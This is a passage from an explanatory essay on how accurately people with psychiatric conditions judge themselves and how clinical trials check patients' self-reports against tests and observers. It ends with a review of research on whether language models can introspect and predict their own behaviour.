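| Cards sorted correctly | 31 | 37 |
| Cards they said they had sorted correctly | 49 | 53 |
| Variance shared by these two counts | 4% | Over 25% |

Both groups claimed about 50% more correct answers than they gave. Some overclaiming is unavoidable, since even a perfect player will confidently get a card wrong whenever the rule changes. But a player who gets half the cards wrong won't trigger many rule changes, so these changes can explain only a few of the 16 to 18 extra claims. There was no healthy group to show how many errors of this kind are normal.

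Twelve people with schizophrenia said they had sorted every card correctly, and eleven of them averaged the highest possible confidence rating. Yet their average score was the same as their group's, and they had been told "wrong" about as often as everyone else in it.

The groups differed most in their final ratings. Actual performance explained 57% of the variation in final self-ratings among people with bipolar disorder. Among people with schizophrenia, it explained no further variation once the researchers accounted for their confidence and card-by-card claims. Rose and Harvey conclude that the participants with schizophrenia remembered their own judgements well and relied on them instead of the feedback.

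A simpler possibility is that the three kinds of report agree because they come from the same belief. A woman who believes from the start that she is good at this sort of task may say "yes" after each card, feel sure of it, and give herself a high mark at the end. She could do all this without remembering any of the cards. She may also have forgotten the feedback. Tercero and colleagues cite evidence that poor verbal working memory goes with poor card sorting in schizophrenia.

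They compared only totals, so their results can't show whether participants were more likely to say "yes" after a correct answer than after an error. In *A meta-cognitive Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in people with schizophrenia*, Gorora, Dalkner and colleagues (2024) analysed responses card by card for 99 people with schizophrenia and 76 with bipolar disorder. Those with schizophrenia made fewer correct judgements about their sorting. After a sorting or judgement error, the two groups were equally likely to make another. After a correct judgement, people with bipolar disorder were more likely than those with schizophrenia to get the next card or judgement right.

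People with schizophrenia did no worse than the bipolar group at recovering from errors, but they did do worse after correct answers. This fits rather poorly with the idea that they in particular ignore being told they are wrong. They may make less use of being told they are right. But the difference may also have little to do with self-judgement, because anyone who has worked out the rule gets a run of cards right, and more of the bipolar group had probably worked it out.

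Rose and Harvey write that participants with schizophrenia were more confident from card to card than those with bipolar disorder, but Tercero and colleagues found no such difference. Both groups' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5.

### At home, alone and capable

Rose and Harvey also describe a study in which people received 90 surveys on their phones over 30 days, asking where they were, who was with them and what symptoms they had. Some participants with schizophrenia were at home alone in more than 90% of the surveys. They rated themselves more capable of using public transport, going to the bank in person and shopping in stores than participants who were more often out with other people. They also reported psychotic symptoms more often.

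Rose and Harvey call such reports "impossible" and compare them to delusions. That goes too far if the participants said only that they could do these things, because someone who stays at home may still know how to take a bus. Three surveys a day can also miss a trip to the shops. Rose and Harvey themselves suggest that participants were honestly reporting what they believed they could do if they had to. Oddly, those with the least recent practice gave themselves the higher ratings. Someone who never takes the bus makes no mistakes that would lower his opinion of his skill at it.

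In *Digital Assessment of Metacognition Across the Psychosis Continuum*, Martiadis, Raffone and colleagues (2026) list further reasons why self-ratings may not match daily life, including a lack of opportunity, different views about which activities matter, and observers' mistakes. They also report that observers' ratings usually follow patients' recorded behaviour more closely than patients' own ratings do.

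The participants in the phone study also took five cognitive tests and estimated their scores straight afterwards. Among people with schizophrenia, those with more frequent psychotic symptoms misjudged their scores by more but didn't score any worse. This makes it less likely that poor cognition alone explains the link between psychosis and poor self-assessment. People with bipolar disorder mostly underestimated their scores in this study, though they overestimated them in the card-sorting and immediate-judgement studies.

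### Is confidence itself impaired?

Researchers have long reported that people with schizophrenia are too confident in their errors and too doubtful of their correct answers. But they also tend to do worse on the tasks, and poor performance alone makes confidence less informative about whether an answer is correct.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of metacognitive abilities in individuals with schizophrenia* (Rouy and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this explains the deficit. It combined 42 studies with 1,425 patients and 1,256 healthy people. The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

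| Studies | Difference in metacognitive ability |
|---|---|
| All | −0.57 (−0.72 to −0.43) |
| Task performance not controlled | −0.63 (−0.78 to −0.49) |
| Task performance controlled | −0.23 (−0.60 to 0.16) |

By the overall figure of −0.57, the average patient does worse than about 72% of healthy people. By the controlled figure, the share is about 59%, and there may be no deficit at all. The data from the controlled studies are about twice as likely if there is no deficit as if there is one, which is very weak evidence either way, and the interval for those studies includes the overall figure. The difference between −0.63 and −0.23 is borderline statistically significant, by a rough calculation from the intervals. Rouy and colleagues therefore have good reason to call the usual estimate inflated, but they haven't shown that the deficit disappears.

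A second meta-analysis, *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder* (2023), found a clear deficit of −0.53 (−0.71 to −0.35) in 12 studies of psychosis, all of which had supposedly controlled for task performance. Some had adjusted the difficulty until both groups did equally well, while others had only found no significant difference in performance. The review suggests that including the latter explains why its estimate is larger. That may well be right, because a study with 30 people in each group would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. However, the review found no reliable difference in results between its perceptual studies, which had equalised performance, and the rest.

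Later experiments favour the view that confidence is largely intact. Rouy, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence in visual detection, familiarity and recollection judgments is preserved in schizophrenia*, compared 34 patients with 36 healthy people on three tasks of 100 trials each. Participants had to detect a faint face, say whether they had just seen a particular face, or remember whether it had appeared on a blue background. After each answer they rated their confidence from 0% (sure it was wrong) to 100% (sure it was right). These were the averages:

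| Task | Patients, when right | Patients, when wrong | Healthy people, when right | Healthy people, when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a face | 92% | 86% | 95% | 83% |
| Recognising a face | 85% | 73% | 89% | 73% |
| Remembering the background | 81% | 71% | 87% | 73% |

The patients were not reliably more confident in their errors. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than healthy people's did, but they also did worse on the tasks. For example, they said 51% of the time that a face had been on a blue background when it had not, compared with 28% for healthy people. After adjusting for performance, the researchers found no metacognitive deficit on any task. They had stated in advance that they expected one for remembering the background, which makes it less likely that they chose their analysis to get the result they wanted. They also mention a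 study by Zheng and colleagues that controlled for performance and found no deficit for memory.

The sample was small, and Martiadis and colleagues still describe the evidence as uncertain. But the unadjusted figures matter more to a listener deciding which of a patient's answers to trust. A patient's confidence is a somewhat less reliable guide than a healthy person's, even if the only reason is that the patient remembers less.

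If confidence is mostly intact, the problem may be in how people form an overall view of themselves. Patients with schizophrenia can apparently sense whether a face looked familiar about as well as their memory allows. Yet in the card-sorting study, their final ratings reflected their beliefs and had little to do with their performance. In the phone study, their misjudgements were associated with psychotic symptoms, whereas the 2021 meta-analysis found no correlation between the confidence deficit and any clinical feature.

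But the card-sorting participants also overestimated themselves card by card, so the failure isn't confined to overall ratings. It may matter more that a person judging a face can rely on how familiar it looks, while a card sorter depends on the experimenter's feedback. Patients may monitor their own impressions fairly well but give too little weight to information from other people, which would connect these experiments with cognitive insight. Giving the same patients both tasks, with and without feedback, would test this better than comparing different studies.

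### Depression and realism

In Harris and colleagues' review, nine of the 12 papers that looked at depression and self-assessment found a link. Patients who were more depressed rated themselves lower, and their ratings were often closer to what informants said. But depression can make a rating more accurate by lowering it, without improving insight. If a man overrates himself by 3 points and depression takes 3 points off his rating, the rating will be exactly right. If his rating had been right to begin with, the same drop would have made it 3 points too low.

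Evidence from bipolar disorder supports this second reading. Wels and colleagues describe a study that tracked mood for 30 days and found that more negative mood went with smaller errors of self-assessment in people with schizophrenia but larger errors in people with bipolar disorder. If low mood made people better judges of themselves, it should have reduced errors in both groups. In another study, of 30 people with bipolar disorder, those in a depressive episode rated their cognitive abilities and living skills lower than clinicians did. In a study of 65 patients, those in a manic episode had less insight into their illness and the effects of treatment than those who were depressed or well.

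The idea that sadness makes people more accurate goes back to experiments that the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Students chose whether to press a button, watched whether a green light came on, and judged how much control they had over the light. In some versions they had none. Students who weren't depressed still thought they had some control if the light came on often or won them money, while depressed students correctly said they had little. Psychologists called this *depressive realism*.

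When people have no control, a low estimate of their control is correct, so a habit of giving low estimates can look like accuracy. That habit can't fully explain the result, because the depressed students also judged fairly well when they did have control. But the effect has shrunk as evidence has accumulated. In 2012 Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies and found that depressed and non-depressed people were both too positive on average, and differed by only 0.07 standard deviations.

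In 2022 Amelia Dev and her colleagues repeated the button task with about 380 students and online workers, after publishing their study plan. They found no link between depressive symptoms and either the illusion of control or overconfidence on a second task. Most participants were not clinically depressed, so the result is weak evidence about severe depression. The study is still a fair test of the original claim, because Alloy and Abramson also studied students and measured depression with a questionnaire.

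A narrower version may be true. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* lists an online study of 497 people in which those with more anxious and depressive symptoms were less confident in their visual judgements. After accounting for performance, though, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than other people's did. Such a person's confidence would be a poor measure of how well she had done overall but would be useful for choosing which answers to recheck.

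Depression is also linked with *clinical* insight. Wels and colleagues report that people who are more aware of their illness are sometimes more depressed, which researchers call the *insight paradox*. Learning that one has a serious long-term illness is depressing, especially for a person who believes what others say about people with that diagnosis. Depression could also raise measured insight, since a depressed patient may be more willing to agree that something is wrong with her. The interviewer would then be recording some of her low mood as insight.

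### Agreeing with the psychiatrist

In *The arrogance of insight?* (1993), Rachel Perkins and Parimala Moodley objected that patients count as having insight when they accept the psychiatrist's account of their troubles. A woman who says her voices began after her son's death and are part of her grief may understand her life better than the interviewer does, yet score badly on an insight scale because she doesn't call the voices symptoms.

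If a paralysed patient says she can move her arm, an interviewer can ask her to lift it. There is no such test for a mental illness. The outside measure is a psychiatrist's diagnosis, which rests partly on the patient's own account. Rose and Harvey note that the standard American diagnostic manual lists lack of insight among the features that support a diagnosis of schizophrenia. A patient's denial that she is ill can therefore support the same diagnosis that is then used to judge that she lacks insight.

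Defenders can reply that many delusions are false whatever one thinks of psychiatry. Relatives can confirm, for example, that a man's neighbours moved out a year ago. Patients also often recognise in others what they can't see in themselves. Tercero and colleagues cite the psychologist Milton Rokeach's 1964 book about three men in a Michigan hospital who each believed he was Christ and could see that the other two were mistaken. The men shared enough of the psychiatrist's standards to reject such a claim when someone else made it, so their disagreement with him about themselves wasn't simply a difference in world view.

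Patients whose psychosis has improved with treatment also very commonly say they no longer believe their experiences were real, according to Rose and Harvey. This is better evidence than a psychiatrist's opinion, because these patients have held both views. It isn't decisive, since patients may learn that agreeing with the doctor gets them home sooner. But that motive should weaken once they have left hospital, and Rose and Harvey report that awareness can keep improving for up to a year.

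These replies defend the first two of David's three parts much better than the third. Whether somebody hears voices that have no outside source is a question of fact, but whether she should take a drug that quietens them and makes her gain weight and sleep twelve hours a day depends partly on what she wants. Rose and Harvey acknowledge that people in the United States are generally free to refuse treatment even for a fatal illness, and that a refusal is harder to interpret when the person doesn't know she is ill. A woman who says "I have schizophrenia, and I would rather live with the voices" knows she is ill, but on a scale that adds up all three parts she will score lower than a patient who also recognizes her own illness and takes the drug.

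Including treatment in the score also makes the scales look better at prediction than they are. Researchers often defend the scales by pointing out that patients with low scores are less likely to keep taking their medication, but some of that correlation is built in if the score includes willingness to take it. A fairer test would use only the answers about illness and symptoms to predict who stops taking medication.

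## Why clinical trials measure outcomes outside the patient's report

In a clinical trial, researchers give some patients a treatment and others a placebo or nothing, then compare how the groups do. The easiest way to find out how patients are doing is to ask them, but many trials also test them or ask a clinician or relative.

### Four ways to measure an outcome

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), guidance that companies don't have to follow, describes four types of measure of how patients feel and function:

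| Type | Who or what supplies it | When it is useful | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-reported | The patient | For symptoms and daily life as the patient experiences them | Rating of the worst pain in the past 24 hours |
| Observer-reported | Someone who sees the patient in everyday life, such as a parent | For visible signs and behaviour, especially if the patient can't report reliably | A log of seizures |
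| Clinician-reported | A trained health professional | For signs that take medical judgement to assess | Rating of how severe a patient's psoriasis is |
| Performance | A standard task | For physical or mental abilities, especially if patients may misremember how well they manage | Distance walked in six minutes |

For pain, itch and shortness of breath, the FDA prefers the patient's own report, because nobody else has direct access to the feeling. The purpose of treating pain is also to relieve it, so a painkiller hasn't worked if patients hurt as much as before, regardless of their scan results.

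A two-year-old can't rate pain. The FDA discourages asking a parent to rate it for the child ("How severe was your child's pain?"), because the parent would have to guess. It recommends asking about something the parent can see, such as how often the child held their stomach. But the trial then measures behavior instead of pain, and a drug that made children drowsy might reduce stomach-holding without reducing pain.

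### What a comparison group can't correct

Some errors in self-reports do little harm in a trial. If everyone rates their memory 2 points too high, the error is the same in both groups and disappears when researchers subtract one average from the other. Suppose that each patient's report *R* depends on their true state *T* like this:

$$R = a + bT + e,$$

where *a* is a bias that everyone shares, *b* is how closely reports follow the truth, and *e* is random error. The average difference between the groups' reports will then be *b* times the true difference. The bias *a* drops out, but *b* remains. If patients' reports don't follow their true state at all, *b* is 0, and the trial will find nothing however well the drug works.

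Lack of awareness can have this effect. Henry, Depp and colleagues (2025), in *Performance-based assessments and their correlations with self-reports and informant judgments*, compared people's ratings of their own cognitive abilities with their test scores. The correlation was 0.43 in 114 people with bipolar disorder but −0.02 in 126 people with schizophrenia. A drug could improve cognition in the second group without changing what they say about it. (They might still notice a *change*, since a person can be wrong about how good her memory is and right that it has improved. The study didn't test this.)

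Memory is a separate problem, because a patient may know exactly how she feels now and still misremember last week. The FDA recommends asking about a short, clearly stated period, and suggests comparing answers about the past 14 days with answers about the past 7. Agreement between the two is only mildly reassuring, since both rely on the same memory. A daily diary would be a better standard.

Patients may also understand a question differently from the person asking it. Rose and Harvey describe people with schizophrenia who say they are taking their medication when they have it but don't take it, even while researchers are testing whether they do. Rose and Harvey suggest that these patients count having the medicine as taking it, but cite no study that tested this interpretation. The same answers could come from forgetting or from wanting to avoid a lecture. Researchers could check by asking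 "Did you swallow a tablet this morning?" If patients then answered accurately, the original wording was probably the problem.

Researchers can also count the leftover pills, test the patient's blood, or use an electronic bottle cap that records each opening. An empty or opened bottle doesn't show that anyone swallowed the pills, so the pill count and the cap have a weakness much like the one Rose and Harvey suspect in the patients' answers.

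### The asthma trial

Expectation can affect a report even when the patient understands the question and is describing how he feels right now. *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma* (Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues, 2011) compared an inhaler containing albuterol, a drug that opens the airways, with a drug-free inhaler, sham acupuncture, and no treatment. The researchers assigned 46 people with asthma to 12 visits each, three for each condition, in random order. At every visit, they repeatedly measured how much air the patient could force out in one second over a two-hour period. Patients also rated how much their symptoms had improved.

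The trial figures below for how much better patients felt come from *Placebo Effect Powerful in Asthma* (2011), and the lung function figures come from MDedge, a medical news site.

| | Improvement patients felt | Improvement in lung function | How often lung function improved by 12% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albuterol inhaler | 50% | 20.1% | 77% |
| Placebo inhaler | 45% | 7.5% | 24% |
| Sham acupuncture | 46% | 7.3% | 20% |
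| No treatment | 21% | 7.1% | 18% |

Patients felt about as much better after the sham treatments as after albuterol, but only albuterol improved their lung function much. Their reports alone would have shown no reliable difference between albuterol and a placebo. The patients didn't know which inhaler contained the drug, so blinding was not enough to make their reports follow their lung function.

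The patients' breathing may really have been less distressing after a sham treatment, in which case they were right to say they felt better. But they knew when they were getting no treatment, so some of them may have reported improvement after the shams because they expected it or wanted to be polite. The trial can't separate these possibilities. Their reports were a very poor guide to whether their airways had opened, and someone who feels better while his airways are still narrow may put off treatment he needs. A US government summary, *Study Examines the Placebo Response in Patients With Asthma*, notes that asthma treatment aims both to relieve distress and to improve lung function, so a trial needs to measure both.

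The lung measurements also needed a comparison group, because even without treatment, patients improved by 12% or more, a standard definition of responding to treatment, 18% of the time. NEJM Clinician notes that these patients had stable asthma and that their lungs responded strongly to albuterol, so the results may not apply equally to everyone with asthma.

### Checking whether smokers have quit

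People in a stop-smoking trial know which answer the researchers hope to hear. Many trials therefore test participants' breath for carbon monoxide, or their saliva, blood or urine for *cotinine*, which the body makes from nicotine.

The review *Vaping cessation interventions* cites evidence that about one in nine people who say they have quit fail such a test, and that self-reports can overstate quit rates by as much as 50%. If one claim in nine is false, nine people claim to have quit for every eight who have, an overstatement of only 12.5%. For an overstatement of 50%, one claim in three would have to be false.

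A failed test doesn't show why the report was wrong. The person may have wanted to please a counsellor, or may have thought one cigarette at a party didn't count.

The result also depends on where researchers set the limit. *Association of a Comprehensive Smoking Cessation Program With Smoking Abstinence* describes a programme that treated mostly people with a history of cancer. Staff carried out 8,877 breath tests, and self-reports agreed with 93% of them when the limit was 8 parts per million of carbon monoxide. When the limit was 6, the same answers and breath readings agreed in 87% of tests, about 530 fewer. *Integrating smoking cessation into HIV care settings* found that trials mostly used limits between 4 and 10.

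Patients' reports are sometimes very accurate. In a study of a stop-smoking course, *The effectiveness of the Allen Carr smoking cessation training in companies*, 39 of 95 smokers said they had stayed off cigarettes, and the researchers arranged to test 30 of them. One admitted just before the test to having started again. The other 29 passed with a limit of 10 parts per million, although five would have failed with a limit of "under 6". The late admission suggests that people may answer more honestly when they are about to be tested.

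A small study of Alaska Native families, *Beta-testing the feasibility of a family-based financial incentives smoking cessation intervention*, found that self-report, breath tests and saliva tests agreed in 38 of 41 checks. In two of the other three, people said they had smoked in the past week but passed both tests. In the third, someone who reported no smoking failed the breath test but passed the saliva test. The programme paid people up to $750 for not smoking, so they had little apparent reason to report smoking falsely, and the tests were probably wrong in at least two of the three disagreements.

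These tests also cover only a short period. According to *Vaping cessation interventions*, a cotinine test detects nicotine use from about the past five to seven days, so a negative result can't confirm six months without smoking. Breath tests are of little use for people who vape, because e-cigarettes produce far less carbon monoxide than tobacco cigarettes do.

Researchers also have to decide how to count people who never provide a sample. *Comparative and Cost Effectiveness of Telemedicine Versus Telephone Counseling for Smoking Cessation* asked people who said they had quit to post a saliva sample for $50. It didn't mention the payment until people had said whether they had quit, so that nobody would claim to have quit to get the money. It counted people as smokers if their claims couldn't be verified. This prevents false claims from raising the quit rate, but if one group returns fewer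 samples, its treatment will look less effective than it was.

### Two designs for impaired self-assessment

Trials of drugs for cognitive problems in schizophrenia often need a *co-primary measure*, a second main outcome that reflects everyday functioning, because better scores on memory tests might make no difference to someone's life. The drug has to beat the placebo on both outcomes. Patients' own reports of how well they manage are a poor guide to their everyday functioning, so they don't work well as the second measure.

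In MATRICS-CT, a project that evaluated possible co-primary measures, patients' reports of their everyday functioning shared only 5% of their variance with tests of everyday skills, a correlation of about 0.22 (Harvey, 2011). If a drug improved these skills by 0.4 standard deviations, and self-reports changed only as far as this correlation implies, the reports would improve by about 0.09 standard deviations. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a trial using self-reports would need about 20 times as many patients as one that measured the skills directly.

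Tests of everyday skills avoid this problem, but they don't show whether patients use those skills in daily life. A patient who counts out the right change in a clinic may never go to a shop. Requiring a drug to succeed on two outcomes also makes a trial more likely to miss one that works. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each outcome, and the two results are independent, it has a 64% chance of detecting both.

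Another option is for an interviewer to talk to the patient and to someone who knows the patient, then give a "best estimate" of how well the patient functions. Harvey reports that in a trial comparing two antipsychotic drugs, lurasidone and ziprasidone, interviewers' judgements of cognition were more sensitive to the benefits of treatment than cognitive tests were. He considers this promising, but the interviewers' judgements weren't necessarily more accurate. Antipsychotics reduce hallucinations and delusions, and an interviewer may think that a calmer patient's memory has improved when it hasn't.

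In Alzheimer's disease, patients may lose awareness of their decline during the trial. Trials therefore commonly ask each participant to enrol with a study partner, who can still report on the participant's condition after the participant's own reports have become unreliable.

The FDA's advice about observers applies well to study partners. It suggests setting a minimum amount of regular contact with the patient and, if possible, keeping the same observer throughout the trial. If a husband reports six difficulties at the start and a daughter who takes over a year later reports nine, the patient may have got worse, or the daughter may notice more. The FDA also warns that caregivers' answers may depend on how long the patient has been in the trial. A husband who knows that Alzheimer's disease gets worse may report a decline because he expects one. Trials that require a partner also exclude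 people who live alone and have nobody to bring, so the results may not apply to such people.

### Errors of relatives, clinicians and tests

In Sabbag and colleagues' study of 195 people with schizophrenia, clinicians' ratings tracked patients' everyday skills much better than friends' and relatives' ratings did. Even so, according to Harvey, clinicians' ratings on only two of the six scales correlated significantly with a set of cognitive tests.

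Harvey suggests that relatives may judge poorly because as many as a third may have a psychiatric condition themselves, and that a clinician who rarely sees a patient may do no better. Relatives may instead have been reporting something the tests don't measure. A mother sees whether her son cooks, while a test measures whether he can follow instructions in an office, so her rating could be right about his life and still not correlate with his score. The clinicians and relatives also rated different patients, which may explain some of the difference between them.

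Agreement with the patient is a poor test of a rater. Harris and colleagues report that in Sabbag and colleagues' study, clinicians' average ratings did not differ reliably from patients' own, while relatives' averages differed from patients' on two of the scales. Yet only the clinicians' ratings followed the test scores.

Clinicians have biases too. In Henry and colleagues' study, clinicians' ratings of cognition in people with schizophrenia correlated at 0.41 with test scores and at 0.35 with depression. The clinicians may have mistaken some low mood for poor cognition. If so, a drug that only lifted mood could seem to improve cognition in their ratings.

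Performance tests don't depend on anybody's opinion of the patient, but the FDA lists several ways they can mislead. Someone with stiff fingers may score low on a memory test that requires pressing small buttons. Patients may do badly because they are tired from travelling, or improve because they have taken the test before. Even a good score may be a poor guide to life outside the clinic. In many cases, the FDA advises adding a report from a patient, observer or clinician to find out whether a change in the score makes any noticeable difference.

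### Combining imperfect measures

Several poor measures can be better than one if they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose that each of several ratings correlates at 0.5 with how well a patient really functions. If we average *k* of them, the correlation between the average and the truth is

$$\frac{0.5\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)c}},$$

where *c* is how strongly the ratings correlate with each other. If their errors are independent, they correlate only because they all partly follow the truth, and *c* is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they also share errors, *c* is higher. The last column uses 0.6.

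| Number of ratings | Correlation with the truth, independent errors | Correlation with the truth, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Three ratings with independent errors are better than six with shared errors, so a trial gains more by adding a different kind of measure than by giving the same relative another questionnaire. Harvey reports that interviewers' ratings on six scales together shared 41% of their variance with tests of cognition and everyday skills, and compares this favourably with 5% for self-reports. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the 41% comes from six scales used together and the 5% from one measure at a time.

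Reports with independent errors are hard to find. If a daughter learns how her father's day went by asking him, her report repeats his mistakes. An interviewer who speaks to both of them may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Researchers can also combine self-report with biological tests. Under the rule in *Mobile health contingency management for smoking cessation among veterans experiencing homelessness*, people who aren't using nicotine replacement or e-cigarettes count as having quit only if they say they have, at least one breath or saliva sample supports their report, and no sample suggests smoking. People who use those products need a negative breath test instead, because nicotine from the products would produce cotinine in their saliva even if they hadn't smoked.

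Suppose a trial gives everyone a breath test and a saliva test, and counts anyone who fails either one as a smoker. Among smokers who claim to have quit, the breath test misses 20% and the saliva test misses 10%. If the errors are independent, only 2% of these smokers will pass both. But if each test also wrongly flags 5% of people who have quit, about 10% of them will be counted as smokers. And the errors aren't fully independent, because both tests detect only recent smoking. A man who last smoked two weeks ago will pass both, so the researchers have to rely on his own report for the part of the month the tests don't cover.

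## Language models' accounts of their answers compared with their behaviour

A smoker who passes every test still knows whether he has smoked, but it is much less clear what information a language model can draw on when it describes itself. A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word of a text is. It writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train it to predict huge amounts of text, mostly written by people, and then to answer questions as a helpful assistant.

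Language models are trained on text that includes many people's descriptions of how they think and work, so a model can produce similar descriptions of itself whether or not they are true. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its answer listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included the claim that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which Gemini had no way of doing, although it is common among human poets.

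Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves. A model that correctly gives its own name and maker has probably learned them from this training or from the instructions that come with each conversation. The forum post *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* adds that a model has little need for access to its own states when it is predicting other people's writing. If it is continuing an online discussion in which a stranger describes her mental imagery, for example, "I" refers to the stranger. This is a reason to doubt that models have such access, but it doesn't settle the matter, because training can produce abilities that nobody intended.

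### What would count as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan propose that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. A model's account of how it wrote a poem fails this test, because imitation of human writers explains the account better. A report that passes came from a Gemini model run at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks among the likely next words. Asked to estimate its temperature, the model answered that it was probably low, because its recent responses had been consistent and not very creative. The report counts as introspective because the low temperature had made those responses predictable, which led the model to the right answer.

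In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think this definition is too generous. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and says that he has a fever, his report is accurate and the fever caused it, but a bystander could have said the same by reading the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that introspection requires a form of privileged access, meaning that it must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

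They tested the temperature example on four models by asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at many different settings. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, but all these judgements were about as accurate as guessing, so the comparison shows only that the models couldn't do the task. The task was also unlikely to reveal privileged access, because the temperature setting takes effect only after the model has calculated its probabilities, so the model can detect it only from the words that result.

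The philosopher Daria Zakharova argues that definitions like Comșa and Shanahan's describe self-monitoring, which is far more common than introspection. A phone monitors itself when it dims its screen because its battery is low. In *Missing the Subject*, she adds that introspection requires a subject who persists over time, which she thinks current models lack. If she is right, even a model whose self-reports were always correct would not be introspecting. Her objection therefore bears more on whether a model has a mind than on whether anyone should rely on its reports. To decide whether to rely on a report, it is more useful to know whether it contains anything an outsider couldn't have worked out.

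### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Nisbett and Wilson tested this in people by comparing participants with outside observers. With language models, the observer can be another model.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a question might give the beginning of a sentence and ask for the second letter of the model's continuation. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the same beginning in a separate conversation and checked whether its continuation matched its prediction.

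Without special training, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on kinds of text that weren't in this training.

| Who makes the prediction | Llama 70B's behaviour | GPT-4o's behaviour |
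|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 48.5% correct | 49.4% correct |
| The other model | 31.8% correct | 36.6% correct |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More examples didn't remove the advantage either, as the accuracy of GPT-4o's predictions of Llama levelled off at about 35%.

The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by retraining it on 1,000 answers from a different model. They gave it no new training in predicting itself, yet where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Memorised facts about its old behaviour can't explain why its predictions matched the new behaviour more often.

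Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own answers. Asked for the second letter of the word it would add to "Near the summits of Mount", a model may internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". Similarly, a person can give the second letter of the first animal that comes to mind without knowing why she thought of that animal. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have privileged access in this sense but does not treat these results as evidence of any awareness of how they process information. It also describes an experiment in which models predicted which of two equally suitable rules they would follow, with accuracy barely above chance.

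Simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict features of longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage on the more practical question of whether they would change an answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that, for short answers, anyone who wants to know what a model would do can give it the prompt.

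### Comparison with a near-copy

Llama and GPT-4o may predict each other badly because they differ in many ways. A woman could guess what her identical twin will order in a restaurant by asking herself what she would order. She would probably do better than a stranger, even though she has no access to her twin's mind. To test whether the twin has privileged access to her own preferences, we should therefore compare the twin's predictions about herself with her sister's predictions rather than a stranger's.

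Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made this kind of comparison with 21 models. Some of the models differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training. None had been specially trained to predict itself.

The outside measure was how likely a model was to write one sentence rather than another. For two sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂, the researchers calculated

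$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

If a model is 1,000 times as likely to write "The keys are on the table" as "The keys is on the table", the difference in natural log probability is about 6.9. The researchers also asked each model directly which sentence was better English, for example, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If models have privileged access, their answers should match their own probabilities better than they match a near-copy's.

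The researchers found that a model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but once they accounted for similarity, its answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models. They got the same result when the models chose between possible next words, and in an analysis of only the largest models.

This result doesn't rule out privileged access. A model's answers about grammar never correlated above 0.25 with its own probabilities, so there was little agreement for privileged access to improve. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that other models or tasks might give a different result.

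The study is consistent with the results of Binder and colleagues, whose models also showed little sign of self-knowledge before training. But it weakens their comparison between models, because they didn't include a near-copy as an observer. The experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed is less vulnerable to this objection, because it compared one model's predictions with its behaviour before and after the change.

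### Self-knowledge or general knowledge

A model can also describe itself correctly by relying on general knowledge. To prevent this, *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) used tasks on which different models give very different answers. In one, a model predicts a particular word of its own future response, such as the seventh. In another, it sees one of its responses and picks which of five similar questions produced it. On average, models with no special training did better at these tasks when the behaviour was their own than when it was another model's (*p* = 0.021).

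However, a model's behaviour is also harder for an outside observer to predict on tasks where models differ widely. The researchers compared each model with the average of the others, and a near-copy of a model might have predicted it as well as it predicted itself.

Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning first, what it would choose in a moral dilemma after reasoning at length. These predictions were closer to its later choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. They say this "definitively shows" that models have access to their longer-term behaviour. But their measure of closeness severely penalises confident mistakes, so asking for a prediction could have improved the score just by making the model hedge.

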